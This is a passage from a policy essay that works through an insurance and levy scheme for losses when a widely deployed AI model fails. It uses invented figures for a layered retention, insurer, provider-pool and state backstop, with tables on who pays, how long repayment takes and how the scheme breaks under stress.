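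Liability also has drawbacks. Victims may already have insurance, such as health cover, and customers then pay a second time through higher prices, according to the LexBlog abstract of Mark Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Trout warns that insurers can reduce liability through legal manoeuvres that don't improve safety, which is a reason to prefer strict liability over rules that require proof of fault. If the provider paid for all of a deployer's lost income, the deployer would have no reason to keep a fallback, which is another argument for leaving part of the loss from outages with deployers.

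Auditors learn more by running a firm's fallback than by asking whether it has one. The cost of audits falls most heavily on small firms, so it is better to start with the software vendors that serve them. Insurers may hesitate to give serious safety advice because courts sometimes hold them liable when it goes wrong. A scheme that uses insurers to inspect their clients may need to protect the insurers from such claims.

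Levies charged after the event make the industry repay the state, but a flat levy treats careful and careless firms alike. Trout is especially critical of the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund because most of its income comes from a fixed tax per barrel, which does not reward oil companies for preventing spills. Reactor owners have been liable for one another's accidents since a 1975 law, but they formed their mutual insurer and an effective self-regulator only after Three Mile Island, when they began paying premiums in advance. The shock of the accident may have mattered more than the timing of the payments. A levy would do more good if it depended on the model and fallback each firm had registered before the failure.

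### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to believe

A government could announce that it won't rescue anyone. If the 1,000 firms in the example believed it, they would all buy fallbacks, and the worst failure would cost $4bn.

Suppose firms don't believe the government's promise not to rescue them, and so have no fallbacks when the model fails. Keeping the promise would then only add bankruptcies, so even a government that made it sincerely has a reason to break it. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy to carry out. Farhi and Tirole argue that authorities in the last financial crisis faced this problem, and that each rescue makes the next promise less credible.

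American law to some extent favours firms that get into trouble together. The Federal Reserve's emergency programmes must be open to a broad class of borrowers, which prevents favouritism but also gives firms reason to think they are safer as a group than alone.

A government can more easily keep a commitment to cover part of the losses than a commitment to cover none. If the law sets the state's share at half, and lower for firms without a tested fallback, officials can prevent the worst damage without breaking the rule. Lawmakers would still come under pressure to pay more, especially if the firms without fallbacks included hospitals.

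The state can also protect a firm's workers and customers without protecting its owners, as it did in the 2023 bank failures, when it guaranteed deposits but not shares. In the example, owners who expected to bear the whole $40m would buy the fallback again, provided they had that much to lose.

Another option is to pay surviving firms to take over failed ones. According to Farhi and Tirole, a later paper by Acharya and Yorulmazer found that doing this with banks has similar effects to a bailout during a crisis, but gives banks a reason beforehand to take different risks from one another. A government could likewise pay staffing agencies whose models still worked to take on the clients and staff of those that had failed. This would be harder if a town's only hospital failed, because the town would have no other hospital to take its patients.

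Farhi and Tirole suggest that if regulation is costly, it should concentrate on the institutions the government would be most tempted to rescue. Among those that depend on AI models, these would include hospitals, payment companies and utilities. The law could require them to keep tested fallbacks whether or not they joined a scheme. The government could then refuse to rescue a retailer without having to let a hospital close.

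## A worked scheme tested at three sizes of loss

The scheme below combines a retention, private insurance, a provider pool and a government backstop for the 10,000 invented firms. Its figures are invented too and serve only to show the method. Each firm that the failure hits loses $10m, and four payers share the loss:

- The firm bears the first $1m.
- Its insurer pays the next $2m, until insurers have paid $6bn in total.
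- A pool of AI providers pays the rest, up to $10bn.
- The state pays everything above that, then recovers its money through a 1% levy on what customers spend on AI models.

Its closest published relative is Stetler's three-tier plan, which starts with the developers' liability insurance instead of the deployers' own cover.

| In $bn | 300 firms hit | 3,000 firms hit | 10,000 firms hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
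| Deployers | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Private insurers | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Provider pool | 2.1 | 10 | 10 |
| State | 0 | 11 | 74 |
| Total loss | 3 | 30 | 100 |

The middle column shows the shared failure that hits 30% of the firms once in 100 years. The state pays nothing until the failure has hit about 1,430 firms, because the pool can pay $7m for each firm up to that point. Above 3,000 firms the insurers' money has run out too, so the state pays $9m of each additional firm's $10m loss. The state therefore pays less than half of the total loss in a moderate failure and more than half in a very large one.

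Insurance against the shared failure would cost each firm about $50,000 a year if investors want the same 8% as before for keeping the $6bn ready. By the same formula, privately insuring the whole $30bn would cost each firm $250,000 a year. Not all of the roughly $200,000 difference is a saving, since providers and taxpayers carry the other layers and providers would pass on some of their cost.

Insurers could probably pay $6bn for one event, but it would be hard on them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, puts yearly cyber insurance premiums at more than $14bn and American cyber claims at about $3bn in 2023. The hypothetical failure would cost insurers about twice that year's American cyber claims, though other kinds of policy would cover some of the loss.

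### How long the levy would last

If customers spend $200bn a year on AI models, a 1% levy raises $2bn a year. That would repay the state's $11bn payout in 5.5 years or its $74bn payout in 37 years. The staffing agency, which pays $60,000 a year for its model, would owe $600 a year.

That calculation ignores interest. If the government borrows at 4%, repaying the $11bn takes 6.3 years. The $74bn costs almost $3bn a year in interest, so a levy that raises $2bn a year never repays it. A levy of about 2.1% would repay it in 30 years. If spending on models grew by 10% a year, the 1% levy would repay the $74bn in about 21 years.

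The $200bn is an assumption, and real figures vary widely with the definition. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81bn at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was about $50bn at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast in July that the world would spend $64bn on AI models and platforms this year. Its November forecast for generative AI models alone was $28bn, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元*, 2026).

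| What the 1% levy applies to | Yearly amount | Years to repay $11bn, no interest | Years to repay $11bn at 4% | Years to repay $74bn, no interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assumed spending | $200bn | 5.5 | 6.3 | 37 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualised revenue | $131bn | 8.4 | 10.4 | 56 |
| Gartner's models and platforms | $64bn | 17 | 30 | 116 |
| Gartner's generative AI models | $28bn | 39 | Never | 264 |

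Anthropic alone reported $33.2bn of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, more than Gartner's narrowest figure for the whole market over the full year, so that figure must leave out much of what providers sell. Legislators drafting a levy would have to decide whether consumer subscriptions count, and whether a model that customers buy through a cloud company counts once or twice.

The law should also use audited revenue instead of annualised figures. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, describes how wrong press figures for one company can be. Anthropic says outsiders haven't verified its annualised figure of $81bn, and its third-quarter revenue of $17bn works out at only $68bn a year.

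However the levy is defined, a failure that hit all 10,000 firms would probably make many of them spend less on AI, and if spending halved, repayment would take twice as long. A levy on commercial insurance policies, which the American terrorism programme uses, would be less affected, but it would also charge firms that never used a model.

### Five ways to break it

Each row below changes one thing about the $30bn failure and shows who would then pay.

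| In $bn | Deployers | Insurers | Pool | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scheme as designed | 3 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| The provider at fault is bankrupt | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Losses surface over five years | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurers exclude the event | 9 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| A third of the deployers are abroad | 6.7 | 6 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Firms need cash before anyone settles a claim | 3, plus the cost of closures | 6 | 10 | 11 |

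The second row assumes that the provider at fault goes bankrupt, that providers pay into the pool in proportion to their enterprise sales, and that the bankrupt one has 55% of those sales. The state's share grows by $5.5bn, and the levy lasts more than eight years instead of five and a half.

Anthropic, the present market leader, looks unlikely to go bankrupt suddenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share-offering documents, finds that it has $131bn on hand, so $5.5bn would take about 4% of its cash. But Anthropic also owes about $70.7bn for computing capacity and leases in the year to September 2027, and some of its contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. If all its customers left, a provider in that position could run out of cash in under two years. It couldn't count on its insurers either, because Anthropic warns in its filing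 that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

Collecting part of the pool's money in advance would therefore help most. The law could also rank the pool's claim on a bankrupt provider ahead of the claims of its computing suppliers.

Suppose a hidden error costs each of the 3,000 firms $2m a year for five years, and the scheme applies its layers to each year separately. Each year the firm pays $1m and its insurer pays $1m, so the loss never reaches the pool or the state. The firms' share is five times as large as in the original design. Insurers would probably not cover the error for all five years. If they excluded it at the first renewal, they would pay $3bn and the firms would pay $27bn.

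The remedy is to count all losses from one faulty version of a model as a single event, with one retention per firm, and to have the policy in force at the first claim cover the later ones. This restores the original split of losses but delays payment. The pool would pay between the second and fourth years and the state in the fourth and fifth, so the providers would have to remain solvent for years after the error was discovered.

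If insurers exclude the event, who pays their $6bn depends on where the pool's layer starts. In the table it starts at $3m of each firm's loss, so the deployers pay the $6bn as well. If the pool instead covered whatever insurers didn't, the state would pay it, since the pool is already exhausted at this size of loss. Firms would be better off, but insurers could then drop the risk at no cost to their customers, and most would.

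It is better to keep the pool's starting point fixed and require insurers to offer the cover, as American law does for terrorism. For providers' own catastrophic risks, Trout describes a stronger threat, a joint underwriting association, through which the state forces insurers to provide cover together. He would use it only if the leading AI companies failed to form a mutual. A similar threat might work for deployers' insurers. Exclusions would also cause disputes because, as Trout and colleagues point out, insurers can't enforce one for upstream model failures without logs showing where the fault lay.

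If 1,000 of the 3,000 firms deploying the model are foreign and the state covers only domestic firms, each foreign firm bears about $4.7m of losses instead of $1m, and the state saves $3.7bn. If foreign customers still paid the levy, they would be repaying a rescue that excluded them.

Exempting foreign firms would cut the levy's base by a third, but the state's bill would also fall by a third, so repayment would still take 5.5 years. The simplest change is for each country to cover the firms on its territory and charge a levy on model sales there, while the pool pays its members' customers wherever they are. Few countries have such state cover, so most foreign firms would wait a long time for it. The foreign share of losses would not always be a third. An order that withdrew a model only from foreign users, as the American order of June 2026 did on paper, could put every loss abroad.

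**Cash in the first week.** A firm that has to wait six months for $9m may close, which would increase its loss. Deployers, their creditors and their staff would then bear a larger share, while the other payers would owe no more than before.

If each of the 3,000 firms needs $0.5m at once, the total is $1.5bn. A pool that had already collected $2.5bn could pay that as a recoverable advance. For 10,000 firms it would need $5bn, twice what it had, and the state would have to lend it the rest. Emergency bank loans could meet some of the need, but a firm that can show a covered loss shouldn't have to borrow against its claim.

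### Without the scheme, and without the pool

Without a scheme, the hypothetical firms receive only what their old insurance policies and contracts pay. The comparison below assumes $2m of cover per firm and, in the cases with a scheme, leaves out the providers' small, capped refunds.

| In $bn, for the $30bn failure | No scheme | Scheme without a provider pool | Full scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
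| Deployers, their creditors and claimants | 23.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Insurers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Providers | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| State | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| Years of levy, without interest | None | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Under the full scheme, insurers pay no more than they might already have to pay under old policies. The scheme mainly shifts $20.8bn of losses away from the firms that the failure happened to hit and the people they owe.

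Without a scheme, much of that sum would depend on lawsuits. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration now favours legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up future conflicts over who pays. Lawsuits also reveal little about what went wrong, because most end in settlements that lawyers draft, with no expert investigation, according to Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Their alternative is a mutual insurer like the one Trout and colleagues propose. All three work for a company that sells AI insurance, but their objection to lawsuits is fair.

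Leaving out the pool makes no difference to deployers on the day of the failure, but the levy lasts twice as long and providers pay only what they can't pass on to customers. It is less clear whether the pool would also make models safer. In the earlier example, $50m a year of extra testing halved the 1% chance of failure. A provider that owes an equal fifth of the $10bn would save an average of only $10m a year by doing that testing. All five providers together would save $50m, which is what the testing costs, so they would gain nothing by making the tests a condition of membership. A better rule would let the pool recover its money over time from the provider at fault.

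The fixed retention also gives deployers little incentive to reduce their losses, as in the earlier fallback example. A backup model that cuts a firm's loss from $10m to $1m saves that firm nothing. If the firm bore 10% of its loss, the backup would save it $0.9m in a failure, and every figure in the first table would stay the same. The scheme should also require a tested backup.

### Questions for a reviewer

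1. Who pays the last dollar if the loss is a tenth of the expected size, and if it is three times that size? Is there a limit above which nobody pays?
2. Which layers exist today? Leung and colleagues rate a government backstop as the arrangement with the most capacity and the worst political prospects, since no large AI loss has yet forced governments to act.
3. If one payer defaults or excludes the event, who takes over its share, and has that payer agreed to it?
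4. Which payers would a failure weaken at the moment they owed money?
5. What exactly does the levy apply to, who audits that amount, and does the levy at least cover the interest on the largest loss?
6. How much cash does the scheme hold on the first day, and how many firms could it keep open for a month?
7. Does a loss that surfaces over five years cost each party the same as a loss that arrives in a week?
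8. Do foreign firms pay for the scheme, and does it pay them?
9. For each party that could prevent the failure, does prevention cost less than that party would save?
10. Has anyone outside the scheme tested it on a detailed scenario? The US Treasury's 2026 exercise for terrorism insurers, which the newsletter AI Frontiers describes, combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Insurers that collect at least $10m from the relevant policies must take part. A similar exercise for an AI scheme should include at least one accident.
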